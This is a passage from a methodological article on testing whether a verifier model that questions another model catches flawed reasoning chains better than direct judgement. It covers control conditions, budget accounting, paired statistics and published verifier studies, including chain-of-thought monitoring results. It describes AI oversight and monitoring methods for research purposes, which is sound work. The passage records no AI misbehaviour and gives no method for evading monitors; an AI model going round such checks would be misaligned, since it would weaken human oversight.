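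Some labels will still be wrong. On one coding benchmark, Elasky and colleagues discovered through debate transcripts that the instructions did not always match the tests that decided which answers were right. Questioning may also expose bad labels because it produces a lot of discussion of each chain. But if the experimenter corrects only the labels that questioning disputes, the corrections will favour questioning. A fairer procedure is to mix the disputed chains with undisputed ones, have experts relabel them all without seeing any verdicts, and apply the changes to every condition.

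The problems should include some the verifier can solve and some it can't. Before seeing any chains, the verifier can attempt each problem several times in separate sessions. This gives a success rate for each problem, which lets the experimenter report results for easy and hard problems separately.

A verifier's acceptance of an answer can be a good sign with one pair of models and a bad sign with another, and an average over both pairs could hide this. When Sedoc and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to question Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, the answers Haiku accepted without revision were right 15.2% of the time, compared with about 22% for the rest. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5, the accepted answers were right 59.0% of the time, compared with 31.0% for the rest. The researchers' explanation is that Haiku challenged answers it partly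 recognised and accepted those it couldn't assess. Problems that the verifier always solves are also a poor test, because they may leave little for questioning to improve.

### Seven conditions

No single study supplies the following set of conditions, which combines controls from separate studies. Each one uses the same chains and the same verifier:

1. **Direct judgement.** The verifier reads the chain once and gives a verdict.
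2. **Direct judgement with the questioning budget.** The verifier gives several independent verdicts or thinks for longer, using as much computation as condition 5.
3. **Extraction.** The verifier writes out the premises, steps and links, then gives a verdict.
4. **Fixed questions.** The verifier writes all its questions in advance, and the respondent answers them in one turn.
5. **Adaptive questioning.** The verifier asks one question at a time and can base each on the earlier replies.
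6. **Transcript only.** A fresh copy of the verifier reads the chain and the finished exchange from condition 5, then gives a verdict.
7. **Neutral questions.** The verifier receives an exchange as long as the one in condition 5, but the questions don't test the argument.

Condition 2 needs care because a model may not use all the thinking it is allowed. Tran and Kiela found that the visible thinking of Google's Gemini 2.5 models levelled off well below the requested budget when a model worked alone, so they added an instruction to identify ambiguities, propose interpretations and choose one before answering. The instruction mostly helped the Gemini models and often hurt Qwen3-30B. An experimenter should try both longer thinking and repeated verdicts, choose whichever works better on a separate set of chains, and record how many tokens the verifier actually used.

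Zhang and colleagues provide a formal template for condition 5. The verifier must ask at least one question, each later question can depend on the whole exchange, and the verifier rejects if it reaches the limit without deciding. The first rule keeps this condition distinct from direct judgement. When Sedoc and colleagues had one model play both roles in a single response, it always accepted unless they required a challenge. However, automatic rejection at the limit could lower false acceptance even if the questions were useless. A fair comparison should instead require a final verdict in every condition.

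Condition 6 has a precedent in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The judge read the finished arguments in one version of the debates and could ask for clarification after each round in the other. These versions produce different transcripts, so a difference in accuracy could come from the judge taking part or from what the debaters said. Giving a fresh verifier the same transcript removes this ambiguity.

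The experimenter has to remove the first verifier's verdict from the transcript, along with remarks such as "That settles it." The number of questions can also reveal the verdict if the first verifier stops asking as soon as it accepts the chain. Asking the same number of questions about every chain avoids this.

A neutral question for the 16/64 chain might be "Which digit appears in both numbers?" or "Can you write the second step as a full sentence?" The replies also need to match in length. Khan and colleagues limited each whole transcript to 900 words. They allowed 300 words per argument with one model and 150 with two, so that the judge received a similar amount of text either way.

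*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) shows why a neutral control matters. It compared debate among ten copies of a model with two alternatives, one in which each copy saw reasoning about unrelated problems and one in which each copy only revised its own answer. On a hard set of arithmetic word problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right 25.6% of the time with a single unrevised answer and 58.8% with debate. But it was right 63.2% of the time with unrelated reasoning and 61.0% with revision alone, so seeing reasoning about the same problem gave no advantage.

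Their control is not perfectly neutral. The researchers point out that unrelated reasoning may still contain useful arithmetic methods. The unrelated reasoning was also shorter overall, using 13,410 tokens per problem compared with 18,240 for debate. The reported number of *written* tokens is identical for unrelated reasoning and revision alone in all six combinations of model and question set, which is unlikely if the researchers measured the two separately. An experimenter using neutral questions should measure the length of both conditions and check that they match.

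### What each contrast isolates

Each comparison answers a different question, but none changes only one thing:

| Comparison | What it isolates | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 1 | Writing out the structure | Extra computation and a stricter standard |
| 4 against 3 | New answers from the respondent | The questions may direct attention to weak steps |
| 5 against 4 | Adapting questions over several turns | More calls, more rereading and answers given separately |
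| 5 against 6 | The act of asking | The first verifier's private thinking and attachment to its own suspicions |
| 5 against 7 | The content of the questions, not their length | Critical questions can signal doubt, and neutral ones can suggest that all is well |
| 5 against 2 | The net gain for the budget | The respondent's knowledge and the way the budget is counted |

For a fair comparison between conditions 3 and 4, the verifier should base its questions in condition 4 on the structure it extracted in condition 3. An extra run in which it writes the questions but gets no answers would then show whether writing them is enough to improve the verdict.

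The comparison between 5 and 4 has a similar problem. When the respondent sees all the questions together, it can make its answers consistent. Asking the same fixed questions one at a time would separate the effect of taking turns from the effect of adapting the questions.

To compare 5 and 6, fresh verifiers can read the transcript after each question. This shows when the useful information arrived, which may be early. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, a set of mixed teams averaged 84.6% before any exchange and 87.2% after one, and did not improve further through five rounds. In the work of Elasky and colleagues, the verdict after a single critique matched the verdict after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases for the pairs that benefited.

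Suppose five conditions have equal false rejection rates and these invented false acceptance rates: 40% for a single direct judgement, 28% for direct judgement with the same budget as questioning, 26% for adaptive questioning, 26% for a fresh reader of the questioning transcript, and 39% for neutral questions. The lower rate for adaptive questions than for neutral ones suggests that the adaptive questions brought out something useful. The fresh reader did as well as the questioner, so taking part in the questioning did not help. Adaptive questioning is 14 points better than a single direct judgement, but only two points better than direct judgement with the same budget. A statistical test would then be needed to check whether that two-point difference exceeds chance.

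### Counting the budget

The size of that last difference can depend on how the experimenter counts computation. For example, a verifier might check a 1,000-token chain by asking five 50-token questions, getting a 150-token reply to each, and then writing a 100-token verdict. The verifier makes six calls and the respondent makes five. If each rereads the chain and the exchange so far on every call, together they read 16,250 tokens and write 1,100, excluding instructions and hidden thinking.

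One direct judgement uses 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens. Eleven direct judgements would match the multi-turn questioning in both calls and output tokens, while matching total tokens would allow 15. An experimenter can report both comparisons, along with the time each method takes. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, debate and voting produced the same number of responses and nearly the same amount of new text, but debate took 1.6 times as long.

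The budget must include the respondent's work as well as the verifier's, and should also cover failed attempts, retries and any model that summarises the exchange. If questioning can stop early on easy chains, repeated direct judgement should be able to stop early too, for example once enough verdicts agree. Otherwise part of the gain from questioning may come from using the budget where it is most useful, which doesn't require a dialogue.

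### Keeping the conditions comparable

The verifier must be the same model, with the same settings, in every condition. Otherwise, a stronger verifier in condition 5 could reduce false acceptances even if the questions had no effect. Sedoc and colleagues warn that two sets of GPT-5.4 results they report are not directly comparable because the settings differed. Their questioning runs used the model's standard settings, but the self-consistency figures came from an outside source that had used extended thinking.

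A strong respondent can have much the same effect as a strong verifier. In the three pairs that benefited from a critic, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's own. The weaker judge had largely adopted the stronger critic's verdicts, usually after checking the critic's claims. This can be useful, but perhaps the critic could simply have given the verdict itself. The experimenter should therefore also have the respondent judge each chain directly, in a separate session. This would show how much the verifier added, though it wouldn't replace the main comparison, since the aim may be to avoid trusting the respondent's verdict.

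If the respondent repairs a flawed chain during questioning, the verifier may end up judging the new argument instead of the original. The final question in every condition should therefore be whether the chain *as first written* is sound. Accepting a flawed chain then counts as a false acceptance, even if the respondent has since supplied a valid proof.

Labels can also leak through prompts. An instruction to "defend this incorrect solution" reveals to the respondent that the chain is flawed, and the respondent's replies may reveal this too. The person or model writing the questions must have no information about where the planted error is or whether there is one, because otherwise condition 4 would test expert hints instead of fixed questions. Respondents should receive identical instructions for sound and flawed chains, and file names or step numbers should not reveal which chains were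 edited. Khan and colleagues assigned a model to defend the correct answer and the incorrect one equally often, so that the presence of a defence gave the judge no information about which answer was correct.

Finally, tuning only one condition can reverse a ranking. Smit and colleagues tested a form of debate in which one model is supposed to contradict the other. It was the worst method on a set of medical exam questions, but became the best when they told the contradicting model to agree 90% of the time. They had chosen the 90% setting using a subset of the same questions, so the improvement may partly reflect fitting the setting to those questions. More agreement also lowered accuracy on deliberately counter-intuitive arithmetic problems.

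The baseline's prompt matters just as much. For one pair of models, Elasky and colleagues measured a 14.0-point gain from adding a critic. A simpler judge prompt cut the gain to 7.3 points, mainly because the judge did better without the critic. The experimenter should therefore try the same number of prompts for each condition, using chains that are not in the test, and fix all the prompts before running the test.

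### A strong reader as the baseline

The tasks that Ivanova and colleagues built show why condition 1 deserves as much effort as the new method. They argue that reading a model's chain of thought is one of the best safety techniques available, and works so well that it is hard to tell whether other methods improve on it. They created nine tasks on which GPT-5.2 still fell short when it read the text. They also tested other methods, including probes of the model's internal activations and a simple classifier based on word frequencies. On six tasks, at least one of these methods did better than every version of the GPT-5.2 reader.

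In one task, a method sees part of a chain and predicts whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers ran 50 continuations from each point and kept the example only if at least 45 clearly stopped soon or at least 45 clearly did not. The probes did well. The readers predicted a stop far too often. One version did so in 97% of cases and another in every case, although a stop was the correct answer only half the time.

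The text contains more information about when the model will stop than the readers picked up, since the word-frequency classifier used only the text and still beat them on this task. The readers also failed partly because their threshold for saying yes was too low. Versions that gave a score from 0 to 100 could rank the examples somewhat better than chance, even though they still said yes too often. Ivanova and colleagues tried several prompts and don't claim to have found the best one. Across the seven main tasks, the best readers received both labelled examples and a tuned cut-off. If a new method beat only the untuned readers, its whole advantage could come from the weak baseline.

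In a test of multi-turn questioning, the direct verifier and the questioning verifier should receive the same clear definition of soundness and the same few labelled examples. The direct verifier should also be instructed to find the first step that fails. If it returns a score, the experimenter should choose the cut-off using reasoning chains that are not in the test.

Ivanova and colleagues deliberately favoured tasks on which reading falls short, because they wanted to encourage better methods. An experimenter testing questioning can't choose chains this way. Suppose direct judgement misses each flaw at random half the time, and the experimenter keeps only the flawed chains that direct judgement accepted on its first run. Its recorded false acceptance rate is then 100%. Running it again would lower the rate to about 50%, and questioning would appear to achieve a similar improvement even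 if the questions did nothing. The experimenter therefore has to choose the chains before seeing any verdicts, and keep those that direct judgement gets right.

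## Measuring what questioning adds

When the runs are finished, the experimenter has an expert label for every chain and a verdict on it from each condition. The example below is invented. The same verifier checks 100 flawed chains and 100 sound ones, first by direct judgement and then by adaptive questioning:

| | Direct judgement | Questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chains accepted | 30 | 22 |
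| Sound chains rejected | 8 | 14 |

Questioning accepts eight fewer flawed chains but rejects six more sound ones. Different measures give different answers about whether that is an improvement.

### Error rates and combined scores

In the example, the false acceptance rate (FAR) falls from 30% to 22% and the false rejection rate (FRR) rises from 8% to 14%. The usual way to combine the two is

Balanced accuracy = 1 − (FAR + FRR)/2.

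Balanced accuracy is 81% for direct judgement and 82% for questioning. A verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin gets 50%. Some researchers instead use Youden's index, 1 − FAR − FRR, which is zero for those three verifiers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing such an index with both underlying rates and their confidence intervals.

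Other combined scores weight the errors differently. F1, as ProcessBench defines it, rises from 79.5 to 81.8 when applied to these whole-chain verdicts, because it is higher when a verifier's two rates are similar. Ordinary accuracy depends on the share of chains that are flawed. If only 10% were flawed, questioning would lower accuracy from 89.8% to 85.2%, and a verifier that accepted every chain would beat both methods by scoring 90%. Any table of results should therefore list the two rates first.

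An experimenter can also report location accuracy, the share of flawed chains for which the verifier both rejects the chain and names the first wrong step. This leaves out rejections made for the wrong reason. Suppose direct judgement names the right step in 63 of its 70 correct rejections, and questioning in 66 of its 78. The gain from questioning is then three chains instead of eight. In the debate study by Elasky and colleagues, for example, reviewers classed 30% to 75% of the correct rejections for a weak pair of models, depending on the format, as "lucky", meaning that the judge hadn't done the work to justify them.

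### Coverage, precision and the gap

Some verifiers may abstain. The procedure of Sedoc and colleagues vouches only for answers that the verifier accepts and the respondent never revises, and withholds the rest. They judge it by three measures, given here for chains instead of answers:

- Coverage = accepted chains / all chains
- Precision = sound chains accepted / accepted chains
- Gap = precision − share of sound chains among the rest

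"The rest" includes both rejections and abstentions. All three measures change with the mix of chains. If the error rates in the example stay the same and 100 of 1,000 chains are flawed, the results are:

| | Direct judgement | Questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Precision | 96.5% | 97.2% |
| Sound chains among the rest | 50.7% | 61.8% |
| Gap | 45.8 points | 35.5 points |

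Judged by precision, questioning is slightly better. Judged by the gap, it is clearly worse, because it has thrown away more sound chains.

High precision may only mean that most chains were sound to begin with. Accepting every chain here would give 90% precision. In one simulation by Zhang and colleagues, 97.3% of the accepted answers were right, but so were 90.7% of the others, and the verifier had accepted three of the eight wrong initial answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, account for the solver's accuracy by subtracting it from precision. This difference, "verifier gain", estimates the benefit of generating new solutions until the verifier accepts one. It doesn't count sound solutions that the verifier rejects, which is reasonable if the solver can try again, but not if a person has to review every rejection.

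The gap is unreliable when few cases fall outside the accepted group. In the study by Sedoc and colleagues, a debate baseline had a gap of 52.4 points, larger than that of any questioning run. But fewer than ten questions fell outside the baseline's accepted group, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 17.4 to 85.6 points.

Abstentions should be their own category, counted separately for flawed and sound chains, because a verifier could otherwise lower both error rates by declining to judge anything difficult. Comparing methods at equal coverage is also fairer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) varies the confidence a system needs before it answers, plots the error rate among answered cases against coverage, and reports the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*,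 prefer a summary that can be read as the average risk of an undetected failure. At a single threshold, the equivalent for a verifier is the share of all chains that are flawed but accepted, which is 3.0% for direct judgement here and 2.2% for questioning.

### Testing the paired verdicts

Both methods judged the same chains, so the experimenter can look at each chain and see whether its verdict changed. Suppose questioning newly catches 14 flawed chains and newly misses six:

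| Flawed chains | Questioning accepts | Questioning rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judgement accepts | 16 | 14 |
| Direct judgement rejects | 6 | 64 |

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the 20 chains with changed verdicts. If questioning made no difference to the false acceptance rate, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided test doubles the probability of 14 or more heads in 20 tosses:

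*p* = 2 × [C(20,14) + C(20,15) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

where C(20,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains out of 20. A split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time by chance, so the evidence for fewer false acceptances is weak. It doesn't show that questioning has no effect, either. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about −1 to 17 percentage points.

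The strength of the evidence depends on how consistently the changes go in one direction, as well as on the net gain. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with an example of 20 cases, in which a new method fixes eight errors and breaks one correct result. The net gain is seven, one less than in the questioning example, but *p* is about 0.04 because eight of the nine changes were fixes.

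The experimenter should also test the sound chains. Suppose questioning newly rejects nine of them and newly accepts three, for which *p* is about 0.15. Over all 200 chains, questioning then corrects 17 wrong verdicts and makes 15 right ones wrong. Reporting only the eight fewer false acceptances would hide most of these changes. The direction of the net change can also differ between models. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) compared two ways of translating programs from C to Rust with the same budget for each case. The method that checked code while writing it gained 32 cases and lost 15 with one model, but gained four and lost 19 with another.

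A model's verdicts can change even when the method stays the same. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice under the same prompt. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. An experimenter should therefore run direct judgement twice and count how many verdicts change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model, where no true effect exists. If a second direct judgement also turns about 15 right verdicts wrong, there is little reason to blame the questioning for a loss of that size.

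### Repeated runs, related chains and sample size

Running each condition several times reduces this noise, but five runs on 100 chains are not equivalent to one run on 500. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, averages the runs for each question first and then analyses the differences between conditions. Let *d*ᵢ be the false acceptance rate of direct judgement on flawed chain *i* minus that of questioning. With *n* unrelated chains, the standard error of the average difference is

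SE = √(Var(*d*)/*n*).

In the example, *d* is 1 for 14 chains, −1 for six and 0 for the other 80, which gives a standard error of 4.4 points. The confidence interval above extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the eight-point difference. Miller advises against lowering a model's randomness setting to get steadier results, because doing so changes the model's behaviour. It can even increase the total variation, since a model that slightly prefers one answer may then give that answer every time.

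Chains that belong to the same problem are also related. A verifier that misunderstands a problem may misjudge all of them. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that models write to check completed tasks, found that false rejections were highly concentrated. Programs that rejected every test case for their task produced 88% to 96% of them. Miller's formula for such clusters adds up the deviations within each problem before squaring them:

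SE = (1/*n*) √( Σ over problems [ Σ over chains in the problem (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*) ]² ),

where *d̄* is the average difference. On one reading test with many questions per passage, clustered standard errors for a model's average score were about three times the ordinary ones. The formula for correlated judges gives a rough idea of the loss here. If each problem has four flawed chains whose differences have a correlation of 0.3, then 100 chains carry as much information as 100/(1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 53, unrelated ones.

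The exact McNemar test also assumes that the chains are independent. One alternative is to decide at random, for each problem, whether to swap the two methods' labels on all its chains, and to repeat this thousands of times. The *p*-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference between the methods is at least as large as the observed one. For a confidence interval, the experimenter can resample whole problems.

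Miller also gives a formula for the number of chains needed to detect a difference *δ*. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, it is

*n* = 7.85 × Var(*d*)/*δ*².

Detecting the eight-point reduction in false acceptance would take about 237 unrelated flawed chains, and detecting the six-point rise in false rejection would take about 254 unrelated sound ones. If false acceptance fell by two points instead, and verdicts still changed on 20% of chains, detecting the difference would take about 3,900 flawed chains. Most of the uncertainty in the invented 200-chain experiment therefore comes from its small size.

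Extra runs help only up to a point because they don't reduce the variation between problems. In Miller's example of a test with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6.

Seven conditions give 21 pairs to compare. If none truly differed, about one pair would still appear significant at the 5% level. The experimenter should name the main comparison in advance, questioning against the best alternative at a matched budget, and correct the other tests for multiple comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered analysis to any number of conditions with one statistical model.

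### Better judgement or a stricter threshold

Even a significant fall in false acceptances could mean only that questioning made the verifier more likely to reject any chain, sound or flawed. Signal detection theory offers a first check, because it measures how well the verifier tells sound chains from flawed ones (*d′*) separately from how strict it is (*c*). In the example, *d′* is 1.93 for direct judgement and 1.85 for questioning, while *c* rises from −0.44 to −0.15. By this calculation, questioning made the verifier stricter but no better at telling the chains apart, although its balanced accuracy rose by a point.

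Comparing false acceptance at the same false rejection rate is more informative. Suppose the experimenter makes direct judgement stricter until it also rejects 14% of sound chains. If its *d′* stayed at 1.93, it would accept about 20% of flawed chains, slightly fewer than the 22% for questioning. But a *d′* calculated from one pair of rates assumes that the evidence varies equally among sound and flawed chains, which may not be true. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory that drops this assumption.

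A cruder way to make direct judgement stricter is to reject some of its accepted chains at random. Rejecting 6.5% of them would raise false rejection to 14% but lower false acceptance only to 28%. Questioning does better than random rejection. The experimenter can't tell from the original counts whether a stricter direct judgement would bring false acceptance nearer to 20% or 28%, so this has to be measured.

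The verifier can score its confidence that each chain is sound from 0 to 100. Each cut-off score gives a false acceptance rate and a share of sound chains accepted, and plotting these pairs for all cut-offs produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen sound chain scores higher than a randomly chosen flawed one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when every sound chain scores higher than every flawed one. It requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

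If the two curves cross, each method is better for some users. Someone who can tolerate only a few false rejections should compare the curves where the false rejection rate is low, regardless of the total area under each curve.

A verifier that gives only yes-or-no verdicts can still produce several points on a curve by judging each chain three times and requiring one, two or three acceptances. For questioning, the number of turns can also vary. Zhang and colleagues propose a study of human reviewers that would mainly measure how the two error rates trade off as the number of rounds increases within a fixed budget.

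A change in the threshold alone can change accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models reviewed an assistant's recommendations, either with no account of how the assistant had reached them or with accounts of increasing detail. The material they were given always included the evidence needed to catch every planted error. Without an account, the models accepted about 1% of wrong recommendations and rejected 39% of right ones. With a detailed account, they accepted none of the wrong ones and rejected 60% of the right ones. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but *d′* rose from 2.42 to 2.66.

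That small rise in *d′* means little. When a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, *z* is infinite, so researchers adjust the counts slightly, and *d′* then depends partly on the adjustment. The study also treats rejection as the signal, so its *c* has the opposite sign from the *c* used here.

### What the errors cost

A stricter verifier may still be worth using if false acceptances are very harmful, but this depends heavily on the share of chains that are flawed. With 1,000 chains, of which 10% are flawed, direct judgement would accept 30 flawed chains and reject 72 sound ones, while questioning would accept 22 and reject 126. Questioning would prevent 8 false acceptances but add 54 false rejections. Leaving aside computation, it is worthwhile here only if a false acceptance is more than 54/8 = 6.75 times as harmful as a false rejection.

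More generally, let *π* be the share of flawed chains, *C*ₐ the cost of a false acceptance, *C*ᵣ the cost of a false rejection, and *k* the extra cost of computation per chain. Questioning pays if

*π* × (fall in FAR) × *C*ₐ > (1 − *π*) × (rise in FRR) × *C*ᵣ + *k*.

With the rates from the example and *k* = 0, the break-even point changes with *π* as follows:

| Share of chains that are flawed | A false acceptance must cost more than |
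|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 false rejections |
| 10% | 6.75 false rejections |
| 1% | 74.25 false rejections |

A balanced test set can therefore make questioning look worthwhile when it would be a poor choice in practice. Chen and colleagues make a similar calculation for their detailed accounts. Assuming that half the recommendations are wrong, they find that the accounts break even when a missed error is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only a tenth were wrong, the figure would be about 135 at the same rates.

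The cost of computation raises the break-even point further. Suppose a false rejection costs $2 of a reviewer's time and questioning costs two cents more per chain than direct judgement. For 1,000 chains, 10% of them flawed, questioning is worth its cost only if a false acceptance costs at least (54 × $2 + $20)/8 = $16, compared with $13.50 if computation were free.

Another useful measure is the number of extra tokens used per extra error caught. In the earlier token count, questioning used 16,250 more tokens per chain than a single direct judgement. Catching each extra flawed chain would therefore take about two million tokens if 10% of chains were flawed, and 20 million if 1% were. The confidence interval for the number of extra errors caught includes zero, so the number of tokens per extra error has no upper limit. If direct judgement has the same token budget as questioning, questioning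 uses no extra computation and its only disadvantage is the additional false rejections.

These calculations assume that both error rates will be the same in use as in the test, which is doubtful if the test errors were planted. They also need an estimate of *π*, and the share of chains a verifier rejects is not a good one. Questioning rejects 20.4% of the 1,000 chains although only 10% are flawed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that a judge's raw pass rate is generally biased in this way. If the error rates are known, the share of sound chains is

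(share accepted − FAR) / (1 − FAR − FRR),

or (0.796 − 0.22)/0.64 = 0.90 here. The correction becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, because the verifier then hardly distinguishes sound chains from flawed ones.

### Information beyond self-consistency

Questioning may also repeat what can be learned more simply by sampling several answers and counting how many agree. If a model gives the same answer in eight independent samples, that answer is more likely to be right, and the reasoning behind it is probably more likely to be sound. The reasoning that passes questioning might mostly be reasoning that led to such answers. The verdicts would then look informative even if they added no information beyond the count.

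The test is to compare accepted and rejected chains that have the same level of agreement. In this second invented example, the verdicts add nothing:

| Agreement among samples | Accepted chains | Sound among them | Rejected chains | Sound among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Low | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Both groups | 100 | 68 (68%) | 100 | 32 (32%) |

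Across all chains, those that questioning accepts are 36 percentage points more likely to be sound than those it rejects. Among chains with the same level of agreement, there is no difference. The overall gap arises only because questioning accepts more of the chains with high agreement.

The Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard method for grouped data, combines the comparisons. If verdicts were unrelated to soundness within a group, the expected number of sound chains among those accepted would be

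(chains accepted × sound chains) / all chains in the group.

The test adds up the differences between the actual and expected numbers across all groups and compares the total with what chance would produce. In the table, the expected numbers are 80 × 80/100 = 64 and 20 × 20/100 = 4. These equal the actual numbers, so the total is zero.

Sedoc and colleagues publish the counts needed for a similar comparison, though for whether answers were right rather than whether chains were sound. Eight samples from Claude Sonnet 4.6 all agreed on 142 of 198 science questions. The agreed answer was right on 96.3% of the 107 questions where the respondent's answer was accepted under questioning without revision, and on 77.1% of the other 35. This difference has a *p* of about 0.002 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. On the 56 questions without full agreement, the majority answer was right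 72.7% of the time where the respondent's answer was accepted without revision and 55.9% of the time otherwise, a difference that could easily be chance.

This suggests that questioning added some information, but part of it may be just another measure of self-consistency. The respondent's first answer in the dialogue works as a ninth sample, and a revised answer is a further sign of instability. The accuracy figures imply that the respondent's final answer differed from the answer that all eight samples gave on at least five of the 35 questions. To exclude this effect, an experimenter can question only chains that end in the majority answer and keep revised answers out of the verdict.

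Agreement among eight samples is also a rough measure of consistency. A model that gives an answer 90% of the time will produce eight matching samples about 43% of the time, so chains with full agreement still differ in how consistent the model is. Questioning could detect some of that difference without examining the argument. The experimenter can test this by using the compute for questioning to draw more samples instead, then checking whether the finer agreement count predicts soundness as well as the original count and the questioning verdict together.

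Direct judgement might pass the same test. To find out what the questions add, the experimenter can group chains by both their agreement and their direct verdict, then, within each group, compare the chains that questioning accepts with those it rejects. This needs many more chains, since some combinations will be rare.

The result can also guide when to use questioning. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* shows that the best policy for combining a weak check with a strong one has two thresholds. In practice, the policy accepts answers that score high on the weak check, rejects those that score low and uses the strong check on the rest. With agreement as the weak check, a system might accept every answer on which all eight samples agree. In the data from Sedoc and colleagues, this would have accepted 12 wrong answers, and the questioning procedure had not given approval on eight of those questions.

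## What experiments have found so far

Sedoc and colleagues ran the experiment closest to multi-turn questioning of a written argument. Their procedure, called prover-verifier deliberation, pairs two language models that were not trained for the task and uses their exchange to decide which answers to trust.

### Prover-verifier deliberation

The respondent answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five sub-claims and a short paragraph of reasoning. The verifier sees these but not the respondent's private thinking. It then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest sub-claim. After a challenge, the respondent may change its answer. When the respondent and verifier are separate models, an exchange normally ends in rejection if the verifier hasn't decided by its twelfth turn.

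An answer counts as high-confidence if the verifier accepts it and the respondent never changes it, even if the respondent changes its argument. In one example from the paper, the question asks how to design a quick test kit for a retrovirus, whose genes are made of RNA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right option but falsely claimed that the RNA *must* be copied into DNA before sequencing. The verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, objected that modern machines can read RNA directly. Sonnet conceded this and argued instead that copying is the standard, validated method, and Haiku accepted the answer.

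The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Sonnet 4.6 gave the answers in every row below, and Haiku 4.5 was the separate verifier. High-confidence answers count as accepted in the figures for coverage, precision and the gap. For self-consistency, an answer is high-confidence if all eight samples agree.

| Method | Calls per question | Coverage | Precision | Gap (points) |
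|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call playing both roles | 1 | 63% | 83.9% | 13.6 |
| Separate verifier | About 3 | 77% | 84.2% | 32.0 |
| Separate verifier, forced to challenge | About 6 | 65% | 89.9% | 29.1 |
| Self-consistency, eight samples | 8 | 72% | 91.5% | 29.0 |

The separate verifier has the largest gap but almost the same precision as the single call. Error rates make the comparison clearer. These counts follow from the published percentages and treat any answer not marked as high-confidence as rejected:

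| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call playing both roles | 20 of 42 (48%) | 52 of 156 (33%) | 0.49 |
| Separate verifier | 24 of 46 (52%) | 24 of 152 (16%) | 0.95 |
| Separate verifier, forced to challenge | 13 of 40 (33%) | 42 of 158 (27%) | 1.08 |
| Self-consistency, eight samples | 12 of 33 (36%) | 35 of 165 (21%) | 1.15 |

A separate verifier rejected fewer right answers than the single call did, but it did not accept fewer wrong ones. Requiring the verifier to raise a challenge reduced false acceptance from 52% to 33% but raised false rejection from 16% to 27%, so most of the change looks like added strictness. There were so few wrong answers that differences of 0.1 or 0.2 in *d′* mean little.

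Self-consistency did at least as well as questioning in this test. It beat the forced-challenge version of questioning on both coverage and precision. To match the coverage of the ordinary separate verifier, self-consistency would have to accept ten more answers. Even if all ten were wrong, 130 of its 152 accepted answers would be right, or 85.5%, compared with 84.2% for the verifier. The advantage of questioning is therefore that it uses fewer calls. A fair comparison would use agreement among three or six samples, but Sedoc and colleagues don't report that result.

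The results also vary widely between runs. An appendix to the same paper reports a coverage of 54.5%, a precision of 93.5% and a gap of 42.4 points for the separate verifier, without explaining why these figures differ from the main results. Zhang and colleagues use the appendix figures in their later paper and confirm that the models were Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. By those figures, the verifier accepted seven wrong answers, compared with 24 in the main results. The two precisions reported for this method differ by more than the precisions of any two methods in the first table.

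### Approval when the samples agree and when they don't

Judged by the majority answer, the verifier's approval added some information to agreement among samples. The next table also shows how often the respondent's own final answer was right. Its totals match the published counts for the forced-challenge version:

| Eight samples | Verifier's verdict | Questions | Majority answer right | Respondent's final answer right |
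|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | Accepted unchanged | 107 | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| All agree | Not accepted unchanged | 35 | 77.1% | 62.9% |
| Some disagree | Accepted unchanged | 22 | 72.7% | 59.1% |
| Some disagree | Not accepted unchanged | 34 | 55.9% | 58.8% |

When all the samples agreed, approval was a good sign that the respondent's answer was right. When they disagreed, accuracy was almost the same with approval (59.1%) as without it (58.8%). This comparison covers only 56 questions, so a true difference of 20 points in either direction is quite possible. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to save computation by questioning only the answers on which samples disagree.

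In at least three of the 22 cases where the samples disagreed and the verifier approved, the majority answer was right and the approved answer was wrong. Replacing the majority answer with the approved one would have lowered accuracy.

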